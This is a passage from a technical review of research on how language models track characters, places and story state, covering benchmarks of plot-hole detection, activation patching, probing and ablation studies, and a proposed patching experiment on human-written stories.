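In 15 of the 25 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans for a formal restaurant. The models seemed more sensitive to the second kind of conflict. This would make sense if they relied on general knowledge. A model can learn how people dress for restaurants from other texts, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from her story.

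The evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. On the psychologists' original stories, a setting conflict raised Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity from 16.0 to 31.3, and a trait conflict raised it from 6.3 to 11.7. The setting conflict caused the larger absolute increase, but both conflicts roughly doubled perplexity. Setting conflicts caused the larger proportional increase in four of the six models, and trait conflicts did in the other two. The probes also did better on setting conflicts, but there were so few stories that a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

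The comparison with people is even weaker. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the target sentence in the setting stories and 1,914 in the trait stories, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These averages don't show how much each kind of conflict slowed readers down, and de Langis and colleagues had too little data to test that.

Mary's story is also a poor test of binding. "Vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" conflict no matter who the vegetarian is, so a model could respond to the two words without connecting either to Mary. If Mary had a friend who ate meat, and one of them ordered the cheeseburger, the model would have to track which of them was the vegetarian.

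### Writing the state down

An earlier study, *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022), tried to make models more coherent by teaching them to describe the state of the world explicitly. The researchers, who also ran the beaker experiments, used simulated games from TextWorld and stories from TRIP, a dataset of plausible and implausible five-sentence stories about everyday physical events, which they describe as open-ended text. They left the stories unchanged and added descriptions of what was true after each sentence.

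They trained BART to do two things with the same internal vectors: continue the text and write out the state. With GPT-3, they put examples of state descriptions in the prompt, so that the model wrote its own description before judging the next sentence. Writing these descriptions by hand takes a lot of work, so they also had the models infer missing ones. If T is the text so far and T′ is what follows, the best guess at the state S is the one that maximises:

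> p(S | T) × p(T′ | S)

The state has to be likely given the earlier text and make the later text likely. Inferring a state this way is easier than predicting it while reading, because the later text rules out many possibilities.

| Model | TextWorld: actions that were possible | TRIP: stories judged correctly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| BART, text only | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| BART, states for half the examples, inference for the rest | 83.4% | 43.6% |
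| GPT-3, text only | 67.4% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3, states for every example in the prompt | 73.9% | 70.7% |

More state information didn't always help. Training BART on the complete state of the game gave 78.0%, no better than text alone. Training it only on facts that the player knew and that could affect the next action gave 81.5%. The researchers couldn't list every fact that might matter in TRIP, because almost anything can happen next in its stories. They wrote states for 16 stories by hand and had GPT-3 infer the rest.

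These results suggest that models of that period had trouble using the state of a story unless they were prompted or trained to make it explicit. They don't show how an ordinary model represents a story, because the experiment trained the BART models to represent states, and the GPT-3 results concern only what the model wrote.

### Oranges in the garage

Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGWORLD*, examined the models' internals more closely, using conversations instead of stories. In one example, a speaker asks whether the other left oranges in the garage, and the other replies that the watermelons are there. This implies that the oranges are somewhere else.

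These texts are only partly free of templates. The researchers took 77 conversations from two existing datasets, one of which, GRICE, is computer-generated, and altered them by hand to make a set of 500. For a second set of 2,114, GPT-4-turbo wrote new conversations and a program altered them. The seven kinds of alteration included adding a "not", changing "and" to "or", and swapping two items, such as oranges and watermelons. Each conversation came with a yes-or-no question, and the alteration sometimes changed the answer.

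The main score, *robust accuracy*, counts a conversation as correct only if the model gets the original and every altered version right. No model exceeded 49% on the handmade set. This is weak evidence that small changes confuse the models, because robust accuracy requires several right answers for each conversation and so is bound to be lower than accuracy on single questions. The alterations barely made the questions harder for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 74.5% of the original questions correctly and 72.1% of the altered ones. Llama also had a strong bias towards answering "no". It was right on 95% of the questions whose correct answer was "no" and 55% of those whose correct answer was "yes".

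The researchers tested entity tracking more directly by cutting off 15 unaltered conversations at different points and asking 364 yes-or-no questions about the people and objects so far. GPT-3.5 got 86% right and Llama-3.1-8B 85%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models evidently retained most of the facts, so some of their mistakes on the main test must have had another cause.

The researchers used two interventions to locate the errors, the first of which was patching. One layer at a time, they replaced the vectors of tokens shared by the original and altered conversations with those from the altered conversation. If the answer shifts towards the altered version, information about the change must already have spread from the altered word to the rest of the text. In one example, the effect jumped between layers 14 and 15 in versions of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers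 had trained further. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared at layer 5 and fell sharply after layer 15. These patterns come from individual examples, so they don't show where models generally update a conversation.

The second intervention was *ablation*, removing part of a model to see what changes. The researchers set the output of one layer's feed-forward component to zero and measured accuracy over the whole dataset. In Phi-3.5-mini, this lowered accuracy at layers 2, 9 and 16 but raised it at layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31. The researchers call theling layers where accuracy rose harmful and suggest that they encode shortcuts or misleading signals.

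This is causal evidence that certain layers contribute to errors, but it doesn't identify a tracking mechanism. Each layer does many things, so removing one might raise accuracy just by weakening the model's preference for a particular answer. The layers that Vashistha and colleagues identify as harmful had the most effect when "and" became "or" and the least when two objects swapped places. The swap is the closest of the seven alterations to a test of binding, because it keeps the same words and changes only the pairings. The experiments don't show which tokens, attention heads or directions connect the oranges with their location.

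### Plot holes in old stories

Fiction written by people comes into the evidence mainly through tests of behaviour. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, collected fairy tales, myths and other short stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. They kept stories of up to 1,200 words and inserted contradictions in several steps:

1. GPT-4o divided a story into three acts and listed facts established in the first.
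2. GPT-4-turbo rewrote the story as if one of those facts were false.
3. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. GPT-4o checked that the result contained a contradiction, and at least three people then judged whether it was a real one.

People accepted 207 of about 300 edited stories, and the researchers added 207 unedited ones. A model had to say whether each story contained an error. In a stricter version, it also had to point to the sentences that conflicted. The strict score gives full credit for correctly saying that there is no error, so a model that always says so gets about 0.5:

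| | Short stories: accuracy | Short stories: strict score | Longer stories: accuracy | Longer stories: strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 0.38 | 53% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 0.58 | 56% | 0.42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
| Students | 76% | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |

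The students were nine English majors who read 50 of the short stories. The longer stories averaged about 2,700 words, and on these even the best model scored barely higher than a strategy of never reporting an error. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on short stories from 55% to 63% but lowered its strict score from 0.52 to 0.47.

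Contradictions appear only in stories that a language model has edited, so a model could in principle identify those stories from a change in style. The low scores suggest that most models benefited little from this cue.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the benchmark to train models but repeats the older scores for comparison, and nobody seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026. The scores are therefore probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

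### Contradictions in stories that models write

A model can also contradict itself in its own fiction. For ConStory-Bench, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts with the help of o4-mini, most of them asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Language models wrote all the stories, and o4-mini then searched them for pairs of passages that conflict. The main measure adjusts for length:

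> error density = number of errors ÷ number of words × 10,000

GPT-5 had the lowest error density, at 0.113. Its stories averaged about 9,000 words, so the checker found roughly one error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.520, GPT-4o 0.711 and MiniMax-M1 3.447. Most errors concerned facts and details, such as a character's eye colour, or the order and timing of events. The original fact usually appeared 15% to 30% of the way through a story, and the contradiction most often appeared near the middle. For errors about geography, the fact and the contradiction were on average 31% of the story apart.

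In a test with 1,000 planted contradictions, the checker found 55%, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. Two professional web novelists found less than a fifth. Because the checker misses many errors, the true densities are probably higher than the published ones, though the ranking of models may still be right.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, tested newer models on 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They compared stories written from a single prompt with stories from systems that divide the work into stages. Agents' Room, for instance, gives plot, characters and scenes to separate agents. MUSE, their own system, plans a story in detail and writes each scene in a fresh session. These are the error densities:

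| Model | Single prompt | Agents' Room | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.520 | 10.520 | 1.247 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.199 | 3.180 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.193 | 2.720 | 1.650 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.067 | 0.840 | 2.117 |

These scores can't be compared directly with the original ones because they come from a different judge and a smaller sample. If the stories were the requested length, GPT-5.5's 0.067 would mean only two or three errors across all 38. Still, a model that writes a long story from a single prompt now seems to contradict itself very rarely, at least in ways that another model detects.

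### Why an inconsistency need not be a tracking failure

The same table gives a reason not to treat contradictions as a measure of tracking. Claude Opus 4.7 made 16 times as many errors per word in Agents' Room as it did from a single prompt, though its ability to track characters can't have changed. Ma and colleagues suggest that in systems with several stages, earlier decisions get buried or left out of what the model receives later. The model can't stay consistent with decisions that were left out. The staged stories may also have more complicated plots, which would give the model more to get wrong.

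*Narrative World Model* (2026) tests models on 176 questions about long fiction. When the system supplied the right chapter, Claude Opus 4.8 answered every question correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one. When a standard search method chose the passages, each model answered only 17.6% correctly. Most of the errors came from the search finding the wrong passage, before the model could track anything. Opus had helped to check the benchmark, which might have favoured it, but that doesn't explain Gemini's score.

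Summaries can introduce a contradiction by leaving something out. Ahuja and colleagues describe a tale in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while asleep. The model may have correctly tracked that the dragon was awake but failed to predict what a reader would need to know.

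When models wrongly reported plot holes, some of the mistakes were clearly tracking errors, such as miscounting the characters who were still alive. Others were errors of interpretation, such as treating a character's bluff as a contradiction or objecting to magic in a fairy tale. To recognise a bluff, a model has to track the facts and also understand why somebody would say something false. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their checker, which can't distinguish an error from a deliberate contradiction, such as one that sets up a surprise ending.

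Chance also affects what a model writes. A model usually picks each word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words, so it can write the wrong eye colour even when the right one has a higher probability. Li, Guo and colleagues measured how spread out these probabilities were in two Qwen models. The spread, called *entropy*, was 12% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole for one model and 19% higher for the other. They conclude that the models tend to make wrong choices when uncertain, rather than erring unknowingly. But errors often involve names, dates and numbers, which may be hard to predict even when the model gets them right. A fairer comparison would use correct passages containing the same kinds of detail.

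Consistency isn't proof of tracking either. A story that never mentions a character's eyes again can't get their colour wrong.

### Interventions on unaltered text

Existing interventions on unaltered passages concern narrative in general. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used short passages from 18 genres, each rated for how strongly it resembled a narrative. The ratings covered the prominence of characters, the ordering of events and the vividness of the world. They then looked for parts of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on passages rated as more narrative.

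The clearest results came from *features*, patterns that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder picks out of a model's vectors. Removing the narrative features made the models worse at predicting text, especially in more narrative passages. Removing the same number of random features did not produce this pattern. Removing narrative features also hurt performance on a test in which a model chooses the coherent ending of a four-sentence story. On the English stories, it reduced accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did in Gemma, and by 6.4 points more in Llama.

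Choosing an ending can require a model to follow characters and events, so some of these features may contribute to tracking, but they may also contribute in many other ways. Some seem to respond to punctuation. When the researchers removed the features most closely related to characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it wrote repair instructions instead. The experiment can't distinguish a failure to track characters from a failure to write a story at all.

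As of late 2026, no published study seems to have swapped two characters' binding signals, or traced a lookback, in an unedited story written by a person. Feng and colleagues intervened only on templates, and Prakash and colleagues only on artificial stories.

Recent work on binding still uses lists. Li and Webb estimated binding IDs from half of their entities and tested them on the other half. This is a good check that the IDs aren't tied to particular words, but it doesn't test them on stories. Oh and Demberg say future work should include tests on more naturalistic narratives.

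## Why are causal tests hard to run on ordinary stories, and which designs help?

To patch a binding signal, researchers need to know who or what is where at the point they test. They need a counterfactual prompt that changes only one binding, tokens that line up between the two prompts, and an output that shows which binding the model used. A box list provides all of this. Oh and Demberg created altered prompts by shuffling the objects among the boxes while keeping the structure of the text, and a shuffled list makes as much sense as the original.

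A story can spoil each of these conditions, as this one does:

> Ruth was in the greenhouse when the storm broke, and her brother Daniel was up in the attic looking for candles. Hail cracked two panes above her head. By the time she reached the house she had glass in her hair, and he had come down with a torch instead.

### Knowing where everyone is

After the first sentence, Ruth is in the greenhouse. By the end of the last, she is in an unnamed room of the house, and Daniel has come down, presumably to the same room. A researcher scoring a model's answer would have to decide whether "hall" and "kitchen" both count as correct.

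In *Grounding Characters and Places in Narrative Texts* (2023), Soni, Sihra and colleagues measured how well readers agree on how a character relates to a place. They took 2,506 passages from Project Gutenberg books, each mentioning a character and a place within ten tokens of each other. They marked 522 as unusable, for example because the place was generic ("a private establishment"). For the rest, annotators chose whether the character was in the place, near it, passing through it, on the way to it, gone from it, or unconnected with it. They chose "unconnected" for 31%. In *Around the World in 80 Days*, for instance, Phileas Fogg wishes to go to Liverpool, but the captain won't take him there.

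When two annotators labelled the same 261 passages, their agreement on the relationship between character and place was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was 0.48 on whether the character was there at that moment or habitually, as a New York policeman is in New York. Much of the difficulty comes from what stories leave unstated. A character looking out of the kitchen window must be in the kitchen, but a passage may mention a riverbank only because a character sitting in a parlour is remembering it. Sentences with no place name nearby, like the last one about Ruth, are probably harder to label, and this sample excludes them.

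### Moving Ruth to the cellar

Suppose a researcher changes "greenhouse" to "cellar" in a story where hail later cracks the panes above a woman and leaves glass in her hair. The later events would no longer make sense, because she is now underground. Vectors from this version would encode that contradiction as well as the new location. Rewriting the later sentences would remove the contradiction, but the two prompts would then differ in several places, any of which could change the answer.

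Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) collected 29,849 repairs of this kind in *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*. One crowd worker changed the second sentence of a five-sentence story, and another rewrote the ending with as few edits as possible. For example, if Pierre goes out at Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, he no longer needs a black cape. In an example from *DTO* (2026), which uses the same task, the weather is changed to rain, so a character ends up wet and cold instead of sneezing with allergies. These collections don't show how often a change affects the rest of a story, because the instructions asked for changes that would affect it.

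The *PASTA* dataset (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2022) is more encouraging, because it shows that a change can stay local, at least in a very short story. Workers picked an unstated fact in a five-sentence story, such as that the lid on a soda was loose, and then revised the story so that the opposite was true. They changed 1.5 sentences on average and left 90.3% of the tokens the same. Of the sentences they changed, 91.9% were ones they had used to infer the fact. Revising a story this way takes skill, though. Ghosh and colleagues found that even minor edits could make a story inconsistent, and they judged only 28 of the first 136 workers proficient.

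A researcher could also cut Ruth's story off after its first sentence, since both versions make sense up to that point. But this removes the hail, the pronouns and the gap before the question, leaving something close to a list with two entries. The most useful stories place a character and then continue for a while without depending on where that character is.

### Lining up the words

Patching normally matches tokens by their position in the two prompts. If "greenhouse" and "cellar" have different numbers of tokens, swapping one for the other shifts every later word in Ruth's story. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, therefore makes both prompts the same length in tokens, and Rai and colleagues kept the length constant in all their pairs.

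Pooling results across stories is harder, since no two stories have the same layout. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labeling stretches of text by their role. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, the one-word "war" and the two-word "Black Plague" both count as the subject. The method then adds up the effects within each stretch.

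Ignoring position is risky because a component can help at one token and hurt at another, and these effects can cancel out. In a test on GPT-2 Small, such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, whereas using a different sample of the data changed 3.9%. The circuits that Haklay and colleagues found with their labels gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness. However, their method needs the roles to come in the same order in every example, so it suits sentences about wars much better than stories.

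When no counterpart of the right length exists, researchers can add random noise to a word's vector. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) treats this as a fallback, because noise can produce vectors unlike any from ordinary text. Adding noise is also a poor test of binding, because it might show that the word "greenhouse" matters to the answer, but it doesn't let researchers predict which wrong answer the model should give.

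Using average vectors avoids the need for a matching prompt. To swap binding IDs, Li and Webb subtracted the average vector for questions about one pair and added the average for questions about the other. This changes only the vector at the question, so there is no need to align two prompts. A researcher could do the same with a story without changing its text.

### Getting an answer out of a story

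Ruth's story, like Marta's, has no point where the model has to name a location. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, avoided this problem by stopping after each sentence and asking Llama-3.1-8B how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They took the model's vectors from a separate run without the question, so the question could not have created the information found in them.

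A linear probe predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the vectors also changed the ratings, which is causal evidence from fairly free text, although the stories were synthetic. But Bigelow and colleagues point out that their concepts apply to the whole story and not to one character. The result therefore isn't evidence about binding, because a model can represent that a story is sad without representing who is sad.

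In their experiments, steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger. Similarly, a patch meant to move Ruth might also move Daniel, so researchers should ask about both when testing binding in stories. Steering a single layer along a probe's direction had little effect because later layers corrected the change, but steering seven layers at once worked. A patch that fails at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the signal is missing.

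### Answers from memory and from common sense

A model can also answer questions about a book because it has memorised the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as evidence of memorisation, which is a high bar because it requires an average of about 87% per token.

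Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost entirely and could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. Such a model could output Harry's location without tracking him. Memorisation could also hide the effect of a successful patch, if the model output the location from the book instead of the patched one.

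*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, screens its stories with five tests. The model must identify a story from its opening, fill in a missing name, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending from a synopsis, and report whether it recognizes the title. The last two are useful because a model may have learned a story's plot without being able to recite its text.

Common sense, such as knowing that people often keep candles in attics, is harder to screen out. The PASTA workers marked the smallest set of sentences from which they inferred each fact. Researchers could delete such sentences from a story and ask the model the question again. Any remaining accuracy comes from guessing, memory or clues that the workers missed.

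### Planting a hidden variable

If researchers control how a text is written, they don't need readers to work out its state. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model, the *teacher*, write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable influenced its word choice.

Jerpelea used Gemma-2-2B as the teacher and steered it at every token along one of eight directions in its vectors, chosen to be unrelated to one another. The hidden variable is which direction is active. The directions form a ring, and at each token the active direction has a 95% chance of staying the same. Otherwise it moves to one of its two neighbours, so it changes about every 20 tokens. A much smaller model, the *student*, then learned from 400,000 of the resulting texts without any information about the steering.

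Anyone who knows the rules of the ring and the teacher's word probabilities can calculate exactly what an ideal reader should believe at each token. If b is the belief, T(i→j) is the chance of moving from direction i to direction j, and p_j(word) is the probability that the teacher writes the next word when steered along j, then:

> new b(j) ∝ p_j(word) × Σᵢ old b(i) × T(i→j)

Suppose the reader is certain that direction 3 is active. Before the next word, the reader's belief is 95% for direction 3 and 2.5% each for directions 2 and 4. If that word is ten times as likely under direction 4 as under either of the others, the belief in direction 4 rises to about 20%. The calculation is exact only if the steering affects later words through the text alone, so Jerpelea had the teacher reprocess the text without steering before each new token.

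A linear probe then tried to read the ideal belief from the student's vectors. Jerpelea compared this student with two others on the same texts:

| Reader | Fit to the ideal belief (R²) | Active direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Student trained on the same directions, with jumps to any other | 0.41 | 52% |
| Student trained on text without steering | Low | Above chance |
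| Ideal reader | 1 | 76.2% |

The second student did nearly as well as the first without having learned the ring, so most of the fit must come from recognising the active direction in recent words. Knowing the ring explains the remaining difference of 0.08, which disappeared on tokens before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

The first student also represented the eight directions in ring order. Jerpelea averaged its vectors for each direction and compared all 2,520 circular arrangements of the averages, and the true order fitted best. The test used only tokens before the first change of direction, because after a change, traces of the previous direction could have produced a ring by themselves. Probes on stories have the same problem, since the words just after Ruth leaves the greenhouse may still carry information about it.

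Jerpelea did no causal experiments. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) ran them on similar beliefs, changing the belief in a model's vectors and checking whether its output matched the new belief. A belief also determines which words should come next, so the intervention might work by changing the word predictions directly. The researchers therefore also steered along a direction that changes the belief but not those predictions. A patch on Ruth's story might likewise make "cellar" more likely without changing where the model places her. Asking the model whether she could see the sky would help to tell the difference.

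A planted variable still differs greatly from a character or an object. It has one value at a time for the whole text, so there is nothing to bind. No event in the text changes it, and each word gives only slight evidence about it, whereas one clause in a story can establish Ruth's location. The text is also only roughly natural, and one excerpt cites a writer called "L3 urea". Jerpelea suggests planting several variables at once. To test binding this way, researchers could attach a separate variable to each of two characters and steer the teacher with each variable only while the teacher writes about that variable's character.

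### Two circuits that also work on ordinary text

For other tasks, researchers have already identified circuits using artificial text and then used interventions to test them on ordinary text. One example is *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. After "A B", some other tokens and another "A", they predict "B". *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used sequences of random tokens to find four induction heads in the model OLMoE. Removing them reduced the model's accuracy on such sequences from 4.8% to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%.

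Xu then removed the same four heads while the model processed web pages from OpenWebText, at places where the next token had already appeared on the page. The heads evidently matter in ordinary text too, since removing them reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing randomly chosen heads and lowered the correct token's score 13.5 times as much.

The exact ratios are less certain because each depends on a single random set of heads. In a related test on Pythia 1B, removing one random set raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other sets gave 8% on average. Removing heads also shows that a model needs them, but not that they pass on the same signal in both kinds of text.

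Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used patching as well as removal. Their circuit in Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The key to the cabinet is". It consists of one attention head and 18 neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward components. They found it on templates, then tested it on 80 sentences from Wikipedia:

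| Test | Templates | Wikipedia sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the correct verb lost when average activity replaces the circuit's own | 78% | 73% |
| Shift towards the other verb form when patching from a sentence with the opposite subject, as a share of a full switch | 83% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the circuit does the same job in both. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand, such as changing "The origins of Imagism are" to "The origin of Imagism is". They used only single-token subjects, and each sentence stopped at the verb. No later text could contradict the change, which makes grammar easier to test than a story. The circuit also failed on templates with an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so it doesn't cover every ordinary sentence.

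Neither study shows that binding carries over to ordinary text, and Wu and colleagues found that circuits can differ even between templates for the same task. Researchers have mostly used stories for observation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, ran small Pythia models on ten stories of about 1,000 words each and measured how much each head attends to the previous token. The results were very consistent across stories, but the study did not intervene on the heads.

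### An experiment on binding in stories

Researchers could use existing methods to test binding directly by patching a vector from a list into an unedited story. In a longer version of the storm story, Ruth is in the greenhouse, Daniel in the attic, Ivy in the kitchen and Sam in the cellar, and the story introduces them in that order.

**Materials.** Writers would produce about 200 new stories of a few hundred words, with the only requirement that four people are in four named places at some point. The researchers would screen the stories with the tests from *ANIMASK* and keep those for which the model answers correctly from the full text but not after the sentences about location are removed. Comparing the new stories with a smaller set of passages from obscure published books would show whether the requirement had made them unusual.

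Three readers would annotate each story by recording where each person is after every sentence, or "unknown", and marking the sentences they relied on. The researchers would test the model only at points where all three readers agree. They should report how many points this excludes, since the ambiguous ones may be the most typical of fiction.

**Intervention.** The researchers would first run the model on a list with the same people and places in a different arrangement:

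> Ivy is in the cellar. Ruth is in the attic. Sam is in the kitchen. Daniel is in the greenhouse. Ivy is in the

They would save the vector at the last "the". Then they would run the story up to the chosen point, add "Daniel is in the", and replace the vector at that last "the" with the saved one. As in *Mixing Mechanisms*, each kind of signal predicts a different answer:

| What the vector carries from the list | Answer in the story |
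|---|---|
| The first place in the order | Greenhouse |
| The name in the question, Ivy | Kitchen |
| A pointer to the answer, cellar | Cellar |
| Nothing the model uses | Attic |

The story stays as written, only one token has to line up, and the next word shows the result. "Greenhouse" would be the most informative answer, because it would mean an order signal from a list also works in a story. "Kitchen" would be weaker evidence, since any method of answering a question about Ivy has to use her name. The patch could produce "cellar" just by carrying over the word itself, so the researchers should also use lists whose answer doesn't appear in the story. They should also make each place the predicted answer equally often, so that a general preference for one room isn't mistaken for a successful patch.

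Stories can introduce people in one order and their places in another, so the researchers would need to record both orders and predict in advance which one the signal will follow.

Three controls would help interpret the results. Applying the same patch from one list to another would show how well the method works in the best case. Patching from one story to another would show whether stories have a signal at that token that researchers can move. Patching in vectors from unrelated questions would show how often the answer changes by accident, and researchers should use many of these vectors because Xu's random sets varied so much. They should choose the layers using lists, then also try patching several neighbouring layers at once.

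The experiment would count against transfer if patches from list to list and from story to story both produced the predicted answers, but patches from list to story did no better than unrelated vectors at any layer. The model would then have a usable signal in each kind of text, but the signal from lists would not work in stories. If patches from story to story also failed, the experiment could not test transfer, because it would not have found the signal in stories. With 200 stories, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% would be about 7 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish a patch that works half the time from one that hardly ever works.

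Failure is a real possibility because Prakash and colleagues found different directions in two sets of belief stories, and those sets were much more alike than a list and a story are.
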